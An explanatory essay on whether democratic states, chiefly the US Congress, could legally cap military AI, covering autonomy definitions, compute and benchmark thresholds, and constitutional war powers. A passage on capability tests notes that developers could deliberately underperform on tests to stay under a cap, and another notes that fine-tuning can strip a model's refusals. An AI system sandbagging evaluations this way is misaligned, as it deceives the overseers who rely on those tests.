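# Whether Democratic States Could Legally Cap How Advanced Military AI Becomes

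## What limiting military AI by law would mean

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces and intelligence services use for work that would otherwise require human perception or judgment, such as recognising a vehicle, ranking targets or planning an attack. A law could restrict what the software can do, how soldiers use it, or how much of it a state buys. In a democracy, the elected legislature passes laws and controls public money, so a cap on military AI depends largely on what the legislature can legally enact and what the government can do without it.

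### What military AI covers

Some weapons choose their own targets. The Blowfish A3, a helicopter drone reportedly sold to buyers in the Middle East, is fully autonomous, according to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of the US Congress. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, says the United States developed such weapons in the 1980s and no longer keeps any.

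Other software proposes targets or plans and leaves the attack to people. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision, to help commanders manage battles and pick targets. Its chief AI officer promised that human judgment would remain central to every targeting decision. That may change. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV, revealed that the Pentagon had quietly revised its targeting doctrine in April, and that the new text describes future systems in which the AI starts an action while a person monitors it.

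Cyber tools attack or defend computer networks. For example, a program might find an unpatched flaw in an enemy's air-defence computers and break in without a technician choosing each step. Lawmakers who write rules for "weapons" can easily leave such a program out, and the Pentagon's policy on autonomy explicitly excludes cyber capabilities.

Armed forces also buy frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, from private companies. The best-known supplier is Anthropic, because of its dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology on February 27, 2026. Yet Breaking Defense reported that the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, was using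 Anthropic's Claude Mythos that June. Staff can use the same model to draft a supply plan and to search code for security flaws, so a rule written for missiles and drones may not cover it.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can choose targets and attack them after someone has switched it on, with no more input from a human operator. This definition comes from the US Defense Department's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists that year. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), replaces "a human operator" with "an operator". Under the current version, a weapon that can select and engage targets without further input counts as autonomous even if an operator can watch it and call it off.

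A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, engages only targets that an operator has selected. A homing missile fired at a particular tank formation is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself for the last few kilometres. The Department of Defense accepts a particular formation of tanks as a selection, but not "any tank of this model", which describes a class of targets.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on US autonomous-weapons policy points out that whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on the operator's role and hardly at all on how sophisticated the machine is. A drone with a crude heat sensor that dives at any running engine is autonomous, while a far more capable targeting system that waits for an officer to approve each strike is not. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that some autonomous weapons use no AI at all.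 A strict ban on autonomous weapons could therefore leave much of the most powerful military AI unrestricted.

States have not agreed on a common definition of autonomous weapons in their international talks, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that American officials and commentators routinely conflate the different categories. A legislature that wants to regulate these weapons would have to write its own definition into the law.

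### Three things a law could limit

An army might plan to buy 5,000 small armed drones. The drones would share their camera images, search an area as a group, and be able to attack armoured vehicles even after losing radio contact with their operator.

A capability limit restricts what a system can do, or how powerful it can be, whether or not anyone uses it. For the swarm, a parliament might forbid software that can pick a target without an operator, or forbid more than fifty drones from acting as one group. It might also cap the computing power used to train the onboard AI. A drone with forbidden software would be illegal even in storage. Officials would have to enforce the rule by examining designs and test results, and the army would lack the forbidden capability even in an emergency, when it most wanted it.

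A use limit restricts what a system may be used for, but not how capable it may become. For example, a parliament could let the army buy fully autonomous drones but forbid soldiers to release them near towns or send them against people. The army would break the law only when someone ordered a forbidden use. Engineers could keep improving the software, and in a war the government could lift the limit overnight because the drones would already have the ability.

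Proposals often mix limits on use with limits on the system itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour nobody can predict, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The first ban is mainly about use, while the second concerns a property of the system that somebody has to test for before the weapon reaches the field.

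The remaining option is to limit numbers or spending. Parliament could fund 1,000 drones instead of 5,000 and let engineers make each one as capable as they can. An army with fewer drones may have more reason to improve them. Legislatures often impose such limits, though rarely with AI in mind. President Trump signed a stopgap funding law on September 2, 2026 that runs to December 11. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), it bars the Pentagon from starting new programmes or raising production rates above the previous year's level. Both rules apply regardless of how capable the weapons are. A drone swarm programme due to begin in the new fiscal year would generally have to wait, while a factory already making drones could continue but not speed up.

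### Kinds of rule, and who can change them

The same limit can sit in several kinds of legal instrument, some of them much easier to undo than others.

| Instrument | Who makes it | What it takes to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Usually a legislature with a large majority, sometimes together with regions or voters | In the United States, ordinarily two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and three-quarters of the states |
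| Statute | The legislature | Another statute; in the United States, both chambers and the President's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber against a veto |
| Authorization act | The US Congress, every year | A later act |
| Appropriation | The legislature, usually every year | A later law; many clauses simply lapse with the budget year |
| Departmental directive | The defence ministry | A decision by the minister or a deputy |
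| Contract | The ministry and a supplier | A new agreement, or an end to the contract |
| Treaty | Governments, often with their parliaments' consent | An agreed amendment; a single state can often withdraw after giving notice |

American defence spending normally involves two laws each year. One of them, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), sets defence policy and establishes or restricts programmes. It authorizes sums of money but does not let the Pentagon spend them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the act. The NDAA appeals to lawmakers because it nearly always passes. Fiscal year 2025 was the 64th in a row with such an act, and that year's text had 794 pages of policy provisions. *Defense Lawmaking* (Chuzi, 2020) notes that legal scholars and most journalists treat the NDAA as a "must pass" bill. A member of Congress who cannot get a separate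 bill on autonomous weapons through both chambers can try to attach the same rule to the NDAA.

An appropriation releases the money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's (2026) draft for fiscal year 2027 opens with "That the following sums are appropriated, out of any money in the Treasury" and then lists the accounts one at a time, starting with about $56 billion for Army personnel.

For the swarm, Congress could use the authorization act to approve the programme and forbid the army to field any drone that attacks without an operator's consent. In the appropriation, it could then provide all, half or none of the money. It could also add a funding bar, a clause that forbids officials to spend public money on a named activity, such as software for selecting human targets. Congress usually has to vote again each year to keep a bar that is part of a yearly appropriation.

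The term "must pass" reflects these bills' record of passing, which doesn't guarantee that they will pass again. Greenberg Traurig reported that neither law for fiscal year 2027 was in force by mid-November 2026. The House had passed its authorization bill by 216 votes to 212, but in July a Senate motion to move towards debate had failed. The vote was 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed to end delay there.

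A third way to fund military AI is reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by simple majority, without votes from the minority party. The administration put $53.6 billion for its Drone Dominance programme into the part of its 2027 request that depends on this procedure, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). If Congress never passes that part, it will have to find the money elsewhere in the budget or leave the programme smaller, so spending could be limited without anyone having voted for a limit.

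A department can issue or replace a directive without a vote. One deputy secretary of defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, and another approved its replacement in 2023. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a further update within 90 days (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). Presidential memoranda are no harder to reverse. Trump used the same document to rescind a national security memorandum that President Biden had signed in October 2024 (Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*). A directive also binds only the department that issues it. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the Pentagon's rules do not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in armed drone use.

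A company can also set limits by contract, selling its model on condition that the buyer not use it for certain tasks. Such a condition binds only that buyer, and a government with other suppliers can buy from them instead. Under the June memorandum, American agencies must end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, according to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Treaties are the only one of these instruments that can bind a rival's army, but they are also the hardest to obtain, because other governments have to agree and, in the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must consent.

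It is not always clear which legal instrument a government needs. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters for the US military's scattered drone efforts. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Congress must authorize a new command of this rank by statute. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, however, the President can create the command under existing law and must notify Congress within 60 days, though the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need new legislation. The second account seems better grounded because it cites the section of the US Code and a precedent, the Space Command that Trump re-established in 2019.

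The officials planning the command have prepared for Congress to do nothing. Vincent reports that they wrote in a November 30 memo that the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if no legislation comes. Legislatures generally face this difficulty when they want to restrain a military programme, because they need a majority to pass legislation, while the executive can often go ahead with the powers and money it already has.

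### The present position

The laws of war apply to every weapon, including autonomous ones. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN-backed treaty with 128 parties. In November 2026 the parties gave themselves two more years to draft an instrument and left open whether it will be binding. The United States does not prohibit autonomous weapons, and its rules on them rest mainly on departmental policy. The Pentagon requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that American officials have deliberately kept flexible. The policy does not limit how capable a system may become. The statutes that the Congressional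 Research Service lists alongside it require the Pentagon to tell Congress about changes, waivers and deployments, but do not require it to keep the policy.

A legal cap on military AI raises three separate questions. The first is whether the legislature may impose it, given the authority that the constitution leaves to the executive in command of the armed forces. The second is whether engineers can test for the forbidden ability and officials or judges can tell when someone has exceeded the limit. The third is whether the cap can survive changes of government at home and last while rivals abroad build what it forbids. A proposal can do well on one of these and badly on another. A parliament might have every right to ban "superintelligent weapons" and still pass a law that nobody can apply. A legislature might also set a clear cap of 1,000 drones, then drop it from the next year's budget.

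## How a law could measure how advanced a system is

A legislature that wants to cap military AI has to choose something that officials can measure. It could measure the computing power used to train a model, test what the finished model can do, or assess how much a weapon does without an operator. It could also limit where and for how long a weapon may operate, or ban certain functions in all systems.

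### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. Engineers count it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a rule of thumb for large language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, or six in total. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

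Officials can check such a figure against the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by how long the chips ran, their top speed and the share of that speed used. Under the Commission's assumptions for Nvidia's H100 chip, this model would occupy about 28,000 chips for 100 days. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts this as a strength of the measure because developers can estimate compute before they build a model, and data centre operators can confirm it.

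Several laws already use training compute as a measure. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the initial training, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). These thresholds trigger duties such as assessing risks but don't limit how large a model developers may build. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a cap under which states would prohibit training above a set amount of compute and check that their rivals do the same.

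A ban needs a more exact count of computation than a reporting duty does. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so a developer that reports 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP may have used anything from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10²⁶. Its model could be above or below a 10²⁶ limit.

Training compute is also a poor measure of how advanced narrow systems are. The Commission cites a weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, which exceeds its compute threshold for general-purpose AI but can only do one thing. The image-recognition software a drone uses to find tanks, by contrast, may need only a tiny fraction of a chatbot's training compute. A compute cap would mainly restrict the general-purpose models that armed forces buy for planning, intelligence and cyber work.

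### How a fixed cap loosens

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. If each year they need only a third as much as the year before, then after three years under a fixed compute cap they can train a model that would have taken 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times the cap at the start. If they need only a sixth as much each year, the model would have taken 216 times the cap.

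Nobody knows the true rate. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 survey by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, found estimates ranging from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its own best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2 and 50.

The estimates differ partly because researchers measure different things. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gets 1.6 times a year when he holds the data and model size fixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gets about 3 from the falling price of running openly available models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, compared test scores with training compute and got 6, with a range of 1 to 50. The highest of these figures comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress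 Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least compute anyone has needed to match a level of performance that others had already reached.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Estimate from | What a fixed cap allows after three years | Where a 10²⁶ FLOP cap must move to hold performance steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Gundlach | 4 times as much | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 times | *The Price of Progress* | 27 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
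| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 216 times | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 1,000 times | 10²³ |
| 60 times | MIRI | 216,000 times | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

The catch-up rate matters most for a cap, because lawmakers want to know how cheaply someone could reach the level they meant to forbid. But the figure of 60 depends on how the author chose to weight each level of performance, so it is better to treat it as a high-end estimate than as a forecast.

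A cap on compute might also slow the algorithmic progress that would weaken it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces 72% of the measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from older LSTM networks to the Transformer design behind today's language models. Its experiments also suggest that such changes save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. If so, past estimates of algorithmic progress partly reflect developers' move to larger training runs, which a cap would stop. Epoch AI is only partly persuaded. The results were extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸. Models have also improved recently without much growth in training compute, which points to better data as a cause, and a cap on compute would not stop developers from improving their data.

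Lawmakers can respond by revising the number. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and may recommend updates, according to National Law Review. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which favours compute thresholds as the trigger for pausing development, would let regulators revise them quickly. That is risky for military AI, because a defence ministry with the power to change the number could raise it. A statute could avoid this by letting officials lower the cap but requiring a vote to raise it. Barnett would go further and restrict research that makes training more efficient. He concedes that compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model.

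### Ways around a compute cap

A developer can also use compute after training, when the model answers a question, for example by having it write out a long chain of reasoning or try a problem hundreds of times and keep the best answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a rough estimate that each tenfold increase in run-time compute improves performance about as much as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual compute would then perform like one trained with about 10²⁷ FLOP, since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. However, Ord notes that many techniques stop helping beyond a certain point, and extra reasoning helps much more with mathematics and programming than with tasks that depend on quick recognition.

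The EU and US thresholds reviewed in Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) don't count run-time compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests making cloud companies track it, but acknowledges that they would have to learn something about what their customers are doing. Ord objects, more fundamentally, that a threshold that includes run-time compute depends on how someone uses the model, so it no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones and in effect becomes a limit on use. Enforcement would be especially hard against an army. Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor or control models at run time and judged none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, as a defence ministry with its own classified data centres would.

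Distillation is another way around a cap. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model picks up much of the larger one's ability. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training compute. If a developer managed the same with the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP model above, the copy would need only 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU's threshold. The Commission's guidelines let developers leave the larger model's training compute out of the copy's total. Armed forces have good reason to want small copies, because a drone can carry only limited computing hardware. According to Epoch AI, a single gaming chip that costs under $2,500 can run models that match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier, though the real gap may be longer because developers often tune small models to do well on particular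 tests.

An army could also buy a large civilian model and adapt it. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A military cap would therefore have to count the civilian training too, or it would miss most of the compute used to train the system. Lawmakers can close some of these gaps with rules for particular techniques. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes halving the threshold for developers who save compute by enlarging a model they have already trained. But a developer who distils a foreign company's model may not know how much compute went into it.

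### Scores on capability tests

Lawmakers could cap performance directly. An examiner would give each model a fixed set of problems, and the law would forbid any model that scored above, say, 80%. A performance cap is closer to what lawmakers care about, and it would catch a small model distilled from a larger one as easily as it would catch a large model. But an examiner can only test a model after someone has trained it.

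Ho and colleagues point out that most AI tests become too easy within years or even months of their release. Two models may both score 98% on an old test even though one is far more capable. To compare such models, they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 tests into a single scale. Epoch AI now publishes an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and reports that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, developers would reach a cap set 10 points above today's best model in about nine months.

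The index would be awkward to use in court. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1 a range of about 141 to 144 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a range of about 143 to 147, so a judge couldn't be sure which side of 143 either model falls on. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a new method for calculating the index, so a statute would have to specify which version applies. A single score can also fail to reflect the ability that matters. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index (166 to 164) but lower on software engineering (164 to 167), which is arguably closer to cyber work.

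Public tests lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so a defence ministry would need its own tests. These might measure how often software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, or how many drones it can coordinate once radio contact fails. The ministry would have to keep the test problems secret and replace them as models improved.

A cap would also give developers a reason to want low test scores, when they normally want high ones. Scores depend heavily on the instructions, surrounding software and run-time compute a model gets, so a test done with little effort could easily make a system look weaker than it is. Independent examiners would need full access to the system and an incentive to bring out its best performance.

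For these reasons, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends using tests to adjust the compute threshold over time, rather than as the main trigger for stopping development. This combination seems more workable than either measure alone, because officials can apply the compute limit before training begins and use the tests to see when it has become too loose.

### Degree of autonomy

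Besides semi-autonomous weapons, the Pentagon recognises two levels of autonomous weapon. Operator-supervised weapons run while a person watches and can stop them, and fully autonomous weapons run without supervision. Engineers can often tell from the design which levels a weapon can operate at, and commanders decide which level to allow.

The same machine can therefore move between levels. Just Security describes the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can recognise and track targets and hunt in coordinated groups. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still has to approve each attack. A law against weapons *able* to attack without approval might make the drone illegal as built, while a law against *using* weapons that way would leave it legal as long as operators kept approving each attack.

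Outsiders may not be able to tell which level of autonomy a weapon was using. Analysts still disagree about whether the Turkish Kargu-2 drone was fully autonomous in Libya, where a 2021 UN report linked it to attacks on retreating forces. The manufacturer disputes that it was.

The boundary can also shift during a mission. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It's unclear whether the swarm would still count as semi-autonomous if it hunted them one by one, because a person approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists.

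### Operating bounds

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states limit how long autonomous weapons operate, over what area, on what scale and against which types of target. An order for the drone swarm might let it operate for thirty minutes inside a five-kilometre square and make no more than twenty attacks, all against armoured vehicles. Tight limits make it more likely that the situation still resembles the one the commander expected when she gave the order.

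Time and area are easy to measure. The drones can log their position and every attack, and investigators can compare the log with the order afterwards. But a drone that relies on satellite navigation may not detect that it has left the square if the enemy jams the signal. A limit on target types is only as reliable as the software's recognition. A swarm that misidentifies a bus as an armoured vehicle will attack it while appearing to comply with the order. Lawmakers must also specify what they are counting. A single-use drone can attack only once anyway, so if each drone counts as a system, "one attack per system" would permit a swarm of 5,000 to make 5,000 attacks.

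Most of these bounds are settings that a technician could change in minutes. They don't limit ability, because an extremely capable system can operate inside a small area for half an hour. A few bounds are physical, such as a drone battery that dies after thirty minutes. That drone can't fly for two hours whatever its orders are, and a parliament could write the battery limit into the purchasing rules as a capability limit.

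### Lists of forbidden functions

A statute could list what no system may do, such as select people as targets, launch nuclear weapons or continue an attack after a recall order. Voters and judges can understand such a list, and examiners can inspect designs and run trials to check for forbidden functions. Lawmakers can also sort systems into categories with different rules, as the Coons–Reed bill in the US Congress does with its two risk levels.

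Lists of abilities work badly for general-purpose models. The European Commission decided that listing the abilities that make a model general-purpose wasn't feasible because there are too many, so it used compute instead. Many military functions are also ordinary abilities used for a different purpose. For example, software that can find flood survivors from the air can also find soldiers. A developer can train a model to refuse military tasks, but Ansari warns that fine-tuning can remove such built-in controls.

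A ban is easier to enforce when the banned function depends on a physical part. A parliament could prohibit any electronic connection between an AI system and a weapon's release mechanism, so that a person has to press the button. Inspectors could check for a wire or radio link without needing to understand the model.

### Two earlier numerical limits

Governments have used numerical limits to cap the power of weapons before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. It also capped the total tonnage of battleships, at 525,000 each for Britain and the United States and 315,000 for Japan. The negotiators defined tonnage as the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew and ammunition but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers, avoiding potential arguments over how full the tanks were.

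Navies soon built cruisers up to the limit, and designers used welding and lighter machinery to get more fighting power out of each ton. Italy's Zara-class cruisers exceeded the limit by more than a thousand tons. The treaty also capped the tonnage of aircraft carriers but not the quality of their aircraft, which improved greatly while it was in force. Lawmakers who cap compute can likewise expect developers to make better use of each operation and move their effort to whatever the law doesn't count. Shipbuilders took years to improve on a design, but AI developers may cut the compute they need severalfold in a single year.

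The Threshold Test Ban Treaty shows that a clear numerical limit can still lead to a long dispute. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. Each side estimated the size of the other's explosions from the seismic waves they produced. The hard rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmitted these waves better than the rock at the American site in Nevada, so a formula calibrated on American tests overestimated the size of Soviet explosions. Congress later used explosive yield in a domestic law that banned research into nuclear weapons below five kilotons.

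In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, but many seismologists thought the readings were consistent with the limit. The dispute eased after 1988, when each country measured an explosion at the other's test site with instruments close to the blast. The treaty entered into force in 1990 with a protocol that allowed such measurements. The two governments had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Any compute cap with a 30% margin of error would need a similar allowance.

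Training compute is more like the seismic reading from a nuclear test than the yield. Officials can measure it well, but they need a formula to estimate from it what the model can do. The right formula depends on the developer's algorithms and data, which change from year to year, unlike the rock at the test site in Kazakhstan.

### Whether targeting software is part of the weapon

Before officials can apply any of these measures, the law has to specify what they should measure. A program at headquarters might take in camera images from two hundred drones, pick out a vehicle and send the nearest drone to attack it. The drone only flies to the coordinates it receives. If the law counts only the drone as the weapon, it doesn't cover the program that chose the target.

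*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out that the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon is based on a function, selecting and engaging targets. The paper argues that the definition should cover whatever performs that function. Its proposed definition includes "any agent" that can do this without a human operator, whether the agent is in a munition or in the software that commands one.

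CSIS bases the argument largely on Ukraine, where drones now carry out roughly 80% of strike missions and software called Delta connects them. A single drone strike still takes three to six people, so both sides have a strong reason to hand more of the work to software. CSIS wants the United States to field this software faster, with clear rules and proper testing, and does not argue for a cap.

CSIS's proposal may be too broad for a statute. It would include any military software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which could cover a program that sends ammunition to an artillery unit. Just Security raises the harder case of AI agents that draft plans for a commander to approve, and it's unclear how the current policy classifies them. A legislature could use a narrower test and count software as part of the weapon when its output sends a munition to a target that no person has selected.

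With that restriction, the argument seems right. Under a narrower definition, an army could comply with a ban on autonomous drones by moving target selection to a server. The wider definition also makes capability limits more practical. Software at headquarters can use large models, which officials can assess by compute and test scores, while drones often run small models that a compute cap would miss.

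### Which measure suits which limit

Training compute and test scores suit a capability limit because officials can apply both to a model before anyone uses it. Compute works best as a first filter. The California report recommends using it, if at all, to identify with little effort which developers deserve closer scrutiny. A military law could do the same, then forbid any model that fails a secret test. If the law also counted the compute used to run a model, it would be closer to a use limit.

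Operating bounds are use limits unless the hardware enforces them. Degree of autonomy and lists of functions can be used to limit either capability or use, depending on how the law is worded. "No drone may be able to select a person as a target" is a capability limit, while "No commander may order a drone to select a person as a target" is a use limit.

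## What the US Congress may forbid the military to build

Congress can forbid the armed forces to build or buy a class of AI system. The Constitution gives it control over which forces exist, what equipment they have and how much they spend, and even lawyers who favour a powerful presidency mostly accept this. The serious disputes are over laws that dictate how commanders fight, because the Constitution also makes the President commander in chief.

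### The powers of Congress

Article I, section 8 of the Constitution lets Congress "raise and support Armies", "provide and maintain a Navy" and "make Rules for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". Congress enacts military law under the last of these powers, including the code that courts-martial apply. The section also lets Congress pass laws that are "necessary and proper" for using its powers.

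The Constitution limits army appropriations to two years, and voters elect a new House of Representatives just as often. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 1* explains that the framers widely distrusted peacetime armies. The Washington security think tank CNAS (2026) says the limit guaranteed that no single Congress could fund a standing army permanently.

The two-year limit on army funding is looser for weapons than for soldiers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 3*, the executive branch reads it as allowing the army to buy equipment with funds available for more than two years. Replacing infantry with drones would therefore shift spending from soldiers' pay, which the limit covers, to equipment, which officials say it does not. The clause on the navy has no time limit. Just Security argues that a 2025 reconciliation law broke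 the two-year rule by funding immigration enforcement, partly through the Pentagon, for four years.

Under Section 9 of the same article, money may leave the Treasury only through an appropriation made by law, so a President has no lawful way to pay for a weapon that Congress refuses to fund.

### The President's power at its lowest ebb

Article II names the President commander in chief but does not list the powers that come with the title. Lawyers usually analyse conflicts between the President and Congress using a 1952 Supreme Court case. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government to take over steel mills so that a labour dispute would not interrupt production. The Court held that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that authority, according to the National Constitution Center's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

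Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* sorted presidential actions into three categories. The President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where whether he has the power often depends on circumstances. When he acts against the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb", and a court asks whether he has any power left after subtracting Congress's powers over the subject from his own.

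If Congress funds the swarm of 5,000 armed drones and authorises the army to field it, a President who sends it into service acts with the greatest authority. If no statute covers whether the drones may attack without an operator's approval, he decides that question in what Jackson called the "zone of twilight". If he defied a statutory cap, his power would be at its "lowest ebb", and he would win in court only if the Constitution gave him a power that Congress cannot limit. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* reproduces the passage in which Jackson urged judges to treat such claims with caution because they threaten the balance between the branches.

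Presidents can sometimes lawfully disregard a statute. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court let the State Department disregard a statute on the passports of Americans born in Jerusalem, because the President alone can recognise foreign states. The question for military AI is whether the President has a similar exclusive power over weapons or fighting.

### How much of war belongs to the President

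In *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb*, Barron and Lederman (2008) examined every case they could find since 1789 in which a President claimed a war power that Congress could not override. They conclude that the President has one protected power, which they call superintendence: he must stay at the top of the chain of command. Congress cannot put a general in charge of a war and shield him from the President's orders, and it cannot write rules so detailed that commanders have nothing left to decide.

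They found much less support for a presidential power to ignore legal limits on how the forces fight. The executive branch did not clearly claim one until 1950, and Presidents before then usually obeyed such limits. In 1940, for example, Franklin Roosevelt gave up a plan to send small torpedo boats to Britain because Attorney General Robert Jackson advised him that a statute forbade it. As of 2008, the Supreme Court had never struck down a limit on the conduct of war for intruding on the President's command.

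Defenders of presidential power argue that a war needs a single commander who can act quickly and secretly and respond to events that no legislature foresaw. They can cite Chief Justice Salmon Chase, who wrote in 1866 that Congress may not interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". The Supreme Court repeated the idea in 2006, though it could have decided the case without it. William Howard Taft, a former President and later chief justice, wrote in 1916 that "Congress could not order battles to be fought on a certain plan".

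Justice Department lawyers went much further after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In an August 2002 opinion on the interrogation of prisoners, they denied that Congress could "set the terms and conditions under which the President may exercise his authority" over wartime operations (quoted in Mansour 2026, *Congressional Authority to Regulate Military Operations*). The department later withdrew the opinion, but Mansour considers its arguments still operative. They matter because Presidents act on their own lawyers' advice, often without court review.

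Presidents also record objections when they sign laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed the authorization act for fiscal year 2026 but objected to sections that restricted his control of the "personnel and materiel" he believed necessary for military missions. According to the White House's *Statement by the President* (2025), his administration would apply those sections "consistent with the President's authority as Commander in Chief". Materiel means military equipment, so a future President could raise the same objection to almost any cap on AI. Trump did not object to section 1535, which creates a committee to prepare the Pentagon for advanced AI. But that section mainly requires a report to Congress by January 31, 2027, so his silence is weak evidence of how he would treat a ban.

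Luban (2008), in *On the Commander in Chief Power*, distinguishes the Bush administration's claim that other branches *cannot* second-guess a commander in chief from its claim that they *should not*. The second claim is often persuasive, since legislators may well choose bad tactics. But a bad law can still be constitutional, and the President can veto it or try to persuade Congress to repeal it.

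Barron and Lederman have the stronger historical argument, at least for general rules and limits on equipment. Chase and Taft were mainly describing the direction of campaigns, which is quite different from deciding which weapons an army should own. Alexander Hamilton, who wanted a strong executive, compared the President to a "first general and admiral" and wrote that raising and regulating fleets and armies belonged to the legislature.

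### No money for a class of weapon

The easiest of four possible statutes would read: "No money under this or any other law may be used to develop or buy drones able to attack a target that no person has selected."

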